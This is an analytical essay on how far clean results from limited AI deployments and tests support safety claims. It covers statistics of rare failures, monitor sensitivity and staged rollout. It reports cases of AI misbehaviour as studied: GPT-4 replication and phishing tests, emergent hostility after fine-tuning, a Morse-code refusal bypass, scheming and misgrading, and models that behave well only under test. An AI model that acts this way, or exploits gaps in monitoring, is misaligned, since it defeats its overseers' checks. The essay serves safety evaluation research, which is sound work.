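# Whether the Absence of Emergent Behaviour in a Limited Deployment Supports Safety Claims for Advanced AI

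## The inference, and when failing to see something is evidence

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems normally try a new system in a bounded deployment, with limits on users, tasks, tools, scale or time, before they let everyone use it. They may run a suite of tests, give some outsiders early access, have their own staff use it for a few weeks, or withhold tools such as web access. If nobody sees the behaviour the developer was worried about, the developer has a clean record. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), tests for dangerous abilities make up a large part of the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it matters how strongly a clean record supports a claim that a system is safe.

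The difficult cases involve emergent behaviour, which nobody designed in and which was not evident from the parts, from a smaller system or from the narrower setting already studied. A safety claim states that a harm will not occur, or will occur more rarely than a stated rate, under stated conditions. People who work on AI safety disagree about how far a clean record supports such a claim. Some use the record to compute a rate, and some treat it as a reason to take the next, slightly larger step. Others think it provides little evidence about systems more capable than those already tried, or that it supports a safety claim only alongside an account of why the system is safe.

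### The form of the inference

The inference is that because a system ran under conditions B and nobody observed behaviour E, E will not occur under conditions C. B is the limited deployment, and C is the set of conditions the safety claim is about. Occasionally C is another week of the same pilot, but more often it involves more users, longer use, new tools or a successor model.

People draw at least three conclusions from the same record: that E is rare under B, that E is rare under C, and that the system cannot do E. They often move from one to another without noticing.

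The most modest conclusion is that E is rare under B, which does not mean that E will not occur. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a nine in ten chance of not appearing in a pilot of 1,000 uses, but will then occur around a hundred times in a million uses of exactly the same kind. Concluding that E is rare under C also requires a reason to think that C resembles B in whatever respects cause E. The claim that the system cannot do E is about ability, and frequency is a poor guide to ability, since someone who has never spoken French at the office may still be fluent.

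OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the language model released in March 2023, shows how easily a failure observed in testing can turn into a conclusion about what a model is able to do. Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the organisation METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself, and set it tasks such as phishing a particular person or installing an open-source language model on a new server. The model was ineffective at replicating. But ARC could not fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task) and did not have the version that OpenAI later released, which could handle longer inputs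 and was better at solving problems. In the card's overview, OpenAI concludes that the current model is probably not yet capable of autonomous replication. Some pages later, it accepts that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final version, with fine-tuning. ARC had observed only that earlier versions failed under its test conditions, whereas the overview draws a conclusion about the ability of a different version, with only the word "probably" to mark the added uncertainty.

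The inference is more of a stretch when applied to successor models. *Declare and Justify* distinguishes existing models, which testers can interact with, from future models, whose capabilities testers can only infer from existing ones.

### What "emergent" covers

The word "emergent" has several uses in this debate, and a bounded deployment can miss the behaviour for a different reason in each.

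"Emergent" can describe an ability that appears as models get larger. Small language models almost always fail at adding three-digit numbers, while much larger models of the same design mostly get the sums right. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card states that novel capabilities often emerge in more powerful models, and identifies long-term planning and the pursuit of power and resources as especially concerning. In such cases, the small model's clean record is accurate because the small model lacks an ability that the large one has.

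The word "emergent" also describes a disposition that arises from narrow training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. A tester who checked only its code would have found the security flaws but missed the other behaviour.

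Finally, some effects come from many agents or users interacting. OpenAI gives the example of several banks that all rely on GPT-4 to think about risks in the economy. Their decisions may become correlated and create a new systemic risk, even if every answer is sensible. Testing one conversation or one bank would not reveal this risk, because it comes from the banks' combined decisions.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

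Whether a clean result is evidence depends on how probable it would have been if the hazard were real. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if the hazard exists by its probability if the hazard does not exist. A ratio of 1 means the observation was equally likely either way and should not change anyone's opinion. The closer the ratio for a clean result is to zero, the stronger the evidence that the hazard is absent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior odds that the hazard exists by this ratio to give the odds after the observation.

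Suppose an assessor thinks, before seeing the record, that there is a 20% chance that a system has some hazard. Her prior confidence that the system is free of it is then 80%, and the odds of the hazard are 1 to 4. She runs a test that would reveal the hazard 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it comes back clean. A hazardous system passes this test 5% of the time and a harmless one always passes, so the clean result multiplies the odds by 0.05. They fall to 1 to 80, a probability of about 1.2%. If the test would reveal the hazard only 5% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.95 and the probability drops only from 20% to about 19%, although she could report in both cases that she looked and found nothing.

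| Chance that the test reveals the hazard, if it exists | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of the hazard afterwards, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 19.2% | 48.7% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% | 50% |

The chance that a test reveals a hazard is the chance that its conditions bring the behaviour about, multiplied by the detection sensitivity, which is the chance that people notice and record the behaviour when it occurs. A behaviour that occurs in half of all tests but that monitors catch only one time in ten has a 5% chance of coming to light in a given test. So does a behaviour that occurs in 5% of tests and that monitors never miss. Better monitoring could raise the chance to as much as 50% in the first case but would make no difference in the second.

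Repeating a test helps only to the extent that the runs are independent. Fifty-nine independent runs of a test that detects a hazard 5% of the time would miss it about as rarely as one run of a test that detects it 95% of the time. If all fifty-nine miss it for the same reason, such as that the test never includes the tool the behaviour requires, they provide no more evidence than a single run.

The bottom row of the table describes a hazard that can appear only under C. The clean record, however long, has no bearing on that hazard unless something links the hazard to behaviour that would appear under B.

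Public reports tend to omit the number in the left-hand column. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says that the companies usually do not explain why they take their results to indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. It also says that they under-elicit, meaning they fail to draw out all that a model can do. Under-elicitation lowers the chance that a test reveals a hazard, and without an explanation outsiders cannot tell by how much.

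### The argument from ignorance

Scientists often reason from negative results, although logic textbooks since John Locke have treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. That argument concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has disproved it. A stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not. But when a drug comes through large trials with no harmful effects, people reasonably become more confident that it is safe, because a harmful drug would probably have hurt somebody in the trials.

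Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, resolved the conflict by treating these arguments as probabilistic. They argue that some have the same structure as inductive reasoning that nobody objects to, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound because of their particular premises and conclusions. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended this approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, with a theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content. The likelihood ratio distinguishes the ghost argument from the drug argument. Nobody would have managed to disprove ghosts whether or not they existed, so the lack of a disproof has a ratio near 1, whereas the trials would probably have gone differently if the drug were dangerous. We therefore can't judge the argument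 "we tested it and saw nothing" until we know what the test would have caught.

The philosopher Elliott Sober reached a compatible conclusion in his 2009 paper on the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. His main example is the fossil record. If finding a fossil midway in form between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be at least slight evidence that they do not, because whatever makes the find more probable makes the failure less probable. But the two pieces of evidence can differ enormously in strength. To use invented numbers, if common ancestry gives searchers a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a fossil and separate ancestry gives them a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, a find favours common ancestry by 1,000 to 1, while a failure favours separate ancestry by only about 1.001 to 1. The slogan is therefore strictly false,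 but in a case like this the absence is too weak as evidence to matter in practice.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that the probabilistic account does not fit the sciences of the deep past, where researchers appeal to missing evidence even when they did not much expect to find any. Brewer argues instead that such appeals are justified because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related, auxiliary hypotheses. This may well describe good geology, but it is hard to see how it would help someone decide whether to release an AI system, since they have to judge how probable a harm is before the investigation is finished. If a clean record is valuable because it prompts further inquiry, that is a reason to keep testing.

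Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The line is a corollary of his argument about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing cannot convincingly demonstrate correctness as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, a condition people tend to omit when they quote him. He therefore held that the engineer must use the mechanism's internal structure.

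Taken literally, the saying is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay about it, lists the exceptions. A tester can try every input if there are few enough. A test also shows the absence of bugs for the inputs actually tried, which may be the only ones that matter. And if a tester can prove that correctness on one member of a class of inputs guarantees correctness on all of them, the tester needs to try only one input from each class.

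These exceptions give little help with language models. Nobody can try every possible request, and the same request can get different answers because models usually pick their words partly at random. Testers also can't safely group requests by meaning, because a model may treat two requests with the same meaning differently. OpenAI reports in the GPT-4 card that, in some circumstances, the model generated images for requests in Morse code that it refused in English. Someone who tested only the English requests would have seen no failures and could have wrongly concluded that the model would refuse the Morse code versions too.

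The AI version of the saying concerns abilities. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that completes a task has conclusively shown that it has the ability, so tests set a lower bound on what a model can do. *Limitations*, part of a textbook on AI safety, states that evaluations cannot conclusively prove that an ability is absent. The same is true of most empirical claims, and it does not mean that failed attempts are no evidence. If skilled people with full access spend months trying to draw out an ability and fail, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. But the saying often holds for the tests that developers actually run, because the chance of revealing the hazard is low or nobody has estimated it.

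### From observed to unobserved conditions

Even an excellent test provides direct evidence only about the conditions in which it was run. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that the unobserved ones will be similar, and that experience cannot justify this assumption without already relying on it. Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration in 1912, in which the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck. A farmer would feed the chicken daily whether he planned to eat it or keep it, so each meal has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a thousand meals together. If a model could distinguish tests from real use and behaved well in tests for that reason, its test record would be uninformative in the same way.

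Hume's argument applies to every inductive inference, including those we rely on when we board an aircraft, so by itself it is no special objection to AI systems. But it is fair to ask for a specific reason to expect C to resemble B. Random sampling would provide one. If a developer drew its pilot users at random from the eventual users and changed nothing else, B would be a fair sample of C. Bounded deployments seldom meet these conditions. OpenAI, for example, consulted more than 50 experts on the risks of GPT-4 and chose its testers for their research or industry experience. Most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and the company acknowledged that its recruitment probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

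The system can also change between B and C while the underlying model stays the same. One of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to tools for searching literature, molecules and the web, planning chemical syntheses, and checking what suppliers sell. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the combination found alternative compounds that the tester could buy. OpenAI pointed out that the same steps might find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Tests of the model without those tools would not have shown this ability. OpenAI also warned that fine-tuning, or prompts that get a model to reason in steps, could produce jumps in capability after release.

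Successor models are even further from the deployment that was observed. Dijkstra thought that people systematically underrate differences of scale, and that two things differing in some respect by a factor of a hundred or more are "utterly incomparable". A baby crawls at about one mile an hour and a supersonic jet flies at a thousand, and neither can do what the other does. This is surely wrong as a general law, because many quantities scale smoothly over much larger ranges. But it is sensible to expect anyone who extends a clean record across two orders of magnitude to give a reason for thinking that the behaviour in question also scales smoothly.

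### Survivorship

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any record people can consult will show that it has not happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases estimates of extinction risk. They deal mainly with natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, though they list artificial intelligence among the human-made ones.

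In their simplest model, P is the probability that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that observers exist afterwards, is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this is 1/11, or about 9%, although the true chance was 50%. Survivors who judge the danger from their past will therefore underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They allow that other information can make up for the bias. For instance, astronomers' knowledge of the stars near the Sun can support the belief that a destructive close encounter is improbable, which the history of the solar system alone could not.

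Thomas (2024) gives the main reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepting the formula but rejecting the conclusion that Ćirković and colleagues draw from it. Surviving for a long time is itself evidence that the risk is low. In the example, a world with a 1/2 chance of catastrophe in each period has about a 0.25% chance of lasting ten periods, while a world with a 1/11 chance has about a 43% chance. Given survival, the frequency in the historical record does understate the underlying risk. But Thomas argues that this effect and the evidence from survival cancel out, so someone with a long enough record should believe that the true rate is close to the observed one.

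Thomas supports the reply with a thought experiment about a Martian who has watched the Earth all along and could have witnessed its end. The Martian and the Earthling know the same history and differ only in which of the two they are, so they should arrive at the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues that the naive estimate is probably all right, though it acknowledges that many capable people disagree.

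Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, at least for the toy model, because evidence still counts even if one could not have observed anything different. Thomas acknowledges that a premise about how to reason from one's own existence remains open to dispute. The answer matters less for advanced AI than one might expect. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the fact that no AI system has ended humanity is no evidence about that risk. If Thomas is right, it is real evidence that the risk has been low with the systems built so far, but it is still difficult to infer from those systems how risky more capable ones would be.

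A more ordinary kind of survivorship can distort AI records directly. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose only people who had survived to 100. If the researcher had picked the ten at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence. A list of AI deployments still running after a year has the same problem. Operators withdraw systems that misbehave badly, so most of the records on the list will be clean whatever the true rate of trouble. Measuring that rate requires a list of every deployment that began a year ago.

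## The case that a clean record supports a measurable claim

A developer that keeps a full count of its trials can use a clean record to set an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how often a particular harm occurs under conditions like those of the test. Much of the claim's strength comes from its modest scope. Making the claim requires no theory of how the system works, outsiders can check the arithmetic, and the developer can calculate before testing starts how strong a claim a clean result would support.

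### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a system has the same chance p of causing some harm, and that the uses are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chance of harm in another. The probability that n uses all pass without harm is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the system has a 37% chance of getting through 100 uses without harm, but slightly less than a 5% chance of getting through 299. So if 299 uses pass without harm, either p is below 1% or something happened that had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians say that such a record rules out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence.

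The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" After 3,000 clean trials, the ceiling on p is about 1 in 1,000.

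The probability that the rate is below 3/n depends partly on what someone believed about the rate beforehand, so 95% confidence is not the same as 95% probability. But someone who starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely will end up with a probability of almost exactly 95%. The distinction matters mainly to people who started with firmer opinions.

Developers often report that they observed zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object to this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, writing that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study of training against scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own goals), in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini did no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about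 1 in 930.

### Harms that nobody notices

A developer can count only the harms that somebody notices. If each use causes harm with probability p, and the monitor catches a harm with probability s (its detection sensitivity), then each use produces a recorded harm with probability ps. The chance of a clean record over n uses is therefore (1 − ps)^n. The rule of three now bounds ps, rather than p, at about 3/n, so the upper bound on p rises to about 3/(ns).

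If a developer has a million clean conversations and a monitor that catches 10% of harmful ones, the ceiling is 30 harmful conversations per million, compared with 3 per million for a perfect monitor. Over a billion more conversations under the same conditions, there could be as many as 30,000 harmful ones, of which the monitor would catch about 3,000, though the true number could also be zero. To lower the ceiling to 3 per million with this monitor, the developer would need ten million clean conversations.

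The developer can estimate s by planting conversations it knows to be harmful and counting how many the monitor flags, because the clean record itself gives no estimate of s. If the monitor flags 10 out of 100, s could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5% and 18%, and at 5% the ceiling on later harms doubles to 60,000. The developer can also plant only cases that somebody has thought of. For a behaviour nobody has imagined, s may be close to zero, in which case even a very large n gives no useful limit.

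We can apply this to a real record. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs over five months, and none reached the highest level of severity. If we assume 30 million independent runs, the ceiling would be 1 in 10 million with a perfect monitor, 1 in a million with a sensitivity of 10%, and 1 in 10,000 with a sensitivity of 0.1%. Because the record contains no real case of the worst behaviour, OpenAI would have to estimate the monitor's sensitivity from planted or simulated cases.

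### How much belief a clean test can shift

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety benchmarks are informative about some claims and not others, and that anyone can calculate which. (A red team is a group that tries to make a system misbehave.) Kaur is replying to some critics who have concluded that benchmarks are close to worthless. The paper sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise, its inputs must represent those of deployment, and good behaviour must extend beyond the prompts tested. Kaur's main results concern the first condition.

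The case rests on what Kaur calls the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an elevated risk and an acceptable one on a given testing budget. It is measured in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds. With a fixed list of prompts, zero failures is the strongest possible evidence for safety, so that result sets the ceiling on such evidence.

Kaur works this out for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and two possible models, one of which fails half as often as the other. If their failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the worse model has about a 0.5% chance of a clean record and the better one about a 7.4% chance. A clean record therefore shifts the odds toward the better model by a factor of nearly 14, or 3.8 bits, and someone who began with even odds would now give a 7% chance that the worse model was the one tested. If the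 rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the chances of a clean record are 99.5% and 99.7%. Either model would almost certainly pass, so a pass provides only 0.004 bits of evidence and lowers the probability that the worse model was tested from 50% to 49.9%.

| Harm rate in question | Clean trials needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate | Value of 520 clean prompts, in bits |
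|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 0.004 |

Each row of the table needs about ten times as many trials as the row above. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a feasible maximum and finds that, for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, no fixed set of prompts within that limit could even halve the odds. That limit looks a little low, since Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI had already checked its o1 model for deception on that many synthetic prompts in 2024. Still, raising it tenfold would only extend testing to harms ten times rarer.

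Kaur also compares a clean record on the 520 prompts with a single failure. They are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two rates is about 1 in 750. For rarer harms, one failure is stronger evidence. At 1 in 100,000, it doubles the odds in favour of the worse model and is about 266 times as much evidence as a clean record. For more common harms, a clean record is stronger evidence, and at a rate of 1% it provides 1.4 times as much as one failure.

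That last comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because at 1% both results favour the better model. The worse model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one two or three times, so even a single failure is evidence for the better model. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure can switch from counting against the model to counting in its favour, which happens at a failure rate of about 1 in 375. A failure counts against the model only below that rate, and a clean record outweighs such a failure only when the rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

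For test designers, the most useful part of Kaur's argument concerns the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. A high rate alone does not make a test informative, because the value of a failed attempt depends on both q1, the chance that the procedure draws harm from an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it draws apparent harm from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of one failed attempt is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). The first section's table assumed that q0 was zero, but in practice a persistent attacker or an overstrict judge can make almost any model look unsafe.

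In Kaur's illustration, a campaign with q1 at 90% and q0 at 10% yields 3.17 bits if it finds nothing. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. If q0 is 85% instead, the campaign succeeds just as often against unsafe models, but finding nothing yields only about 0.6 bits. If q0 is 90%, finding nothing yields no information.

A small number of discriminating attempts can therefore provide evidence that thousands of routine prompts cannot, which supports the statistical view. This requires measuring q1 by running the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Trials must also be counted correctly, so if an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, they count as one trial.

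### What reliability engineers found

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants met these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what perfect performance in testing shows about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate λ, for which the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt), and an observer with no prior knowledge, who treats all values of λ as equally likely. After a time t₀ without failure, the observer's belief about λ follows the curve t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance over that belief gives

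t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a service that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year without failure. Its chance of continuing without failure drops to 95% after only about 19 days. An observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion reached one half.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is quite so ignorant, and they repeat the calculation for an observer with prior beliefs. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasted a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer can reach that conclusion only by believing before the test that the chance was already 45.8%. The test adds the other 4.2 percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of the design.

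When a system is repaired after each failure in testing, large faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them removes less risk. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

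In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test software against an aviation target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. This target implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure would be 114,155 years with ten units on test at once, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem, measured in miles driven.

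Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten units to be tested at once, but AI developers can run far more. A million copies running at once would shorten the wait to just over a year. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already send language models billions of queries a day. Three billion independent conversations, all clean and perfectly monitored, would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in a billion per conversation. AI may be the first safety-critical software for which testing could establish such a low bound. But a record of this size normally comes from wide release, and the developer wanted the record in order to decide whether to release widely.

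### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

A count of zero failures also omits how likely the model was to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1 in 50 chance of complying or a 1 in 50 million chance, but the record shows the same refusal in both cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each test query. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the paper forecasts how the highest value will grow as the number of queries rises.

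The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reason to expect that, at high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits a line to those ten points and extends it to the size of the deployment.

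Suppose that the worst query in a hundred has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has dropped by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it drops by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 30,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. A tester who asked each of the first thousand queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

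Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% were. Their method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast which system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors.

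This method improves on simply recording that no failures occurred, because it can warn of a risk before any failure occurs. But its forecasts are too low a third of the time and have no margin of error, so they cannot yet serve as an upper limit on the risk. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, and always drew test and deployment queries from the same source. To save computing time, most of the chemical experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words.

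Angell and colleagues later addressed that last weakness by using importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model gives any answer another model judges harmful. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries also gave good predictions of the worst cases in the other 70%.

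Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training that makes a failure rarer, push the model in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to count, and extrapolate to the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the rate found by brute force, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. All the evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. The two worst errors on the longer tasks were an eightfold underestimate and a fivefold overestimate.

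Other groups have estimated the probability of much rarer events on smaller models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, then correct the estimate for that adjustment. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent reference values. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unaltered model and repeatedly shift the sampling towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in the failure.

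These estimators can mislead in the same way as a short pilot. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, in small models, methods that search for triggering inputs often find none in the rarest cases and so estimate the probability as exactly zero. Another method avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate. They suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophe might prefer the overestimate, which seems right when the alternative is a false zero.

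The deeper limit is that both methods require someone to define the failure first. Yang and colleagues need a rule that marks each output as a failure or not, and Jones and colleagues need a defined behaviour whose probability they can estimate. The methods can show how near a model is to giving chemical instructions or deleting a database, but not how near it is to an emergent behaviour that nobody has thought to describe. For that behaviour, a developer with a clean record still doesn't know s.

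### Independence and a constant rate

All the ceilings above assume independent trials and a constant rate. Trials are not independent when they come in groups, such as prompts written from one template or conversations with one user. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. For groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts of AdvBench would then count as about 153, and a clean record would put the ceiling at roughly 2% instead of 0.6%.

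Kaur's example from practice is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 out of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and for one of the four prompts about half the samples were judged more harmful. The card supports an estimate of the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not of the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

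A constant rate looks like a very poor assumption for a language model. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocuous rewording also changed the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of answering harmfully when asked one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000 when the question was reworded to ask how to belittle someone on that basis. An estimate as small as the first is unreliable, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by noise.

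The rule of three can still hold when requests differ. If the developer draws its trials at random from the traffic it wants to make a claim about, p is the average rate over that traffic, and the rule limits that average. The limit holds only if the mix of requests stays the same, and changing the mix can matter a great deal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a small language model to define the range of prompts, and swapping in a different small model changed the estimated chance of extreme behaviour by up to a hundredfold.

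Test prompts differ from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't measure how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. A clean record puts no limit on later harm unless there is some reason to link the test prompts to later use. Attackers make that link harder to establish because they change their requests in response to what the model does.

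The definition of "harm" must also stay fixed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to forecast incidents, and tests three definitions of failure. One model, Gemma, failed to refuse in about 14% of its outputs, and another, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in about 6%. A forecast for millions of queries changes greatly depending on whether these outputs count as failures.

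Failure rates can also change over time. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure varies during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment, which takes even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so testers cannot assume that a clean record from before the repair still applies. Language models change in both ways, as a conversation grows longer and when developers retrain the model or alter its instructions.

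A successor model is a larger change still. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's Dean W. Ball on problems the company saw when using an unreleased model internally. Ball warned that new risks can emerge as systems become able to work for longer. An earlier model's clean record would not have set an upper limit on how often those problems occurred, because it came from trials of a different system.

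A statistician could still treat each model as one trial of the developer's methods. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next product will meet its target as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if all n previous products met theirs and the observer began with no opinion. After ten safe models, that chance would be 11 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is the same kind of thing as the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

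## The case for extending use in steps

A developer can run a system on a small scale and, if nothing goes wrong, use that record to justify a somewhat larger trial, which will produce more evidence. On this view, a clean pilot only has to show that harm is unlikely during the next stage of use, not that the system will be safe for its whole life or has a failure rate of one in a billion. Regulators of aircraft and medicines also widen approval in stages.

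Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how large the next step can be. Their main example is the self-driving car. A new type of car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver, and no company can drive that far before it starts selling cars. So they ask instead how likely a fleet is to get through a limited period, such as the next year, without an accident.

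### Conservative Bayesian inference

The answer depends on what people believed before the trial. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who began with no knowledge, gave a system only an even chance of repeating its clean record. Real assessors know more, but a standard Bayesian calculation requires them to give a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone could do honestly for complex software. Many assessors instead choose a distribution because it is mathematically convenient, and that choice partly determines their conclusion.

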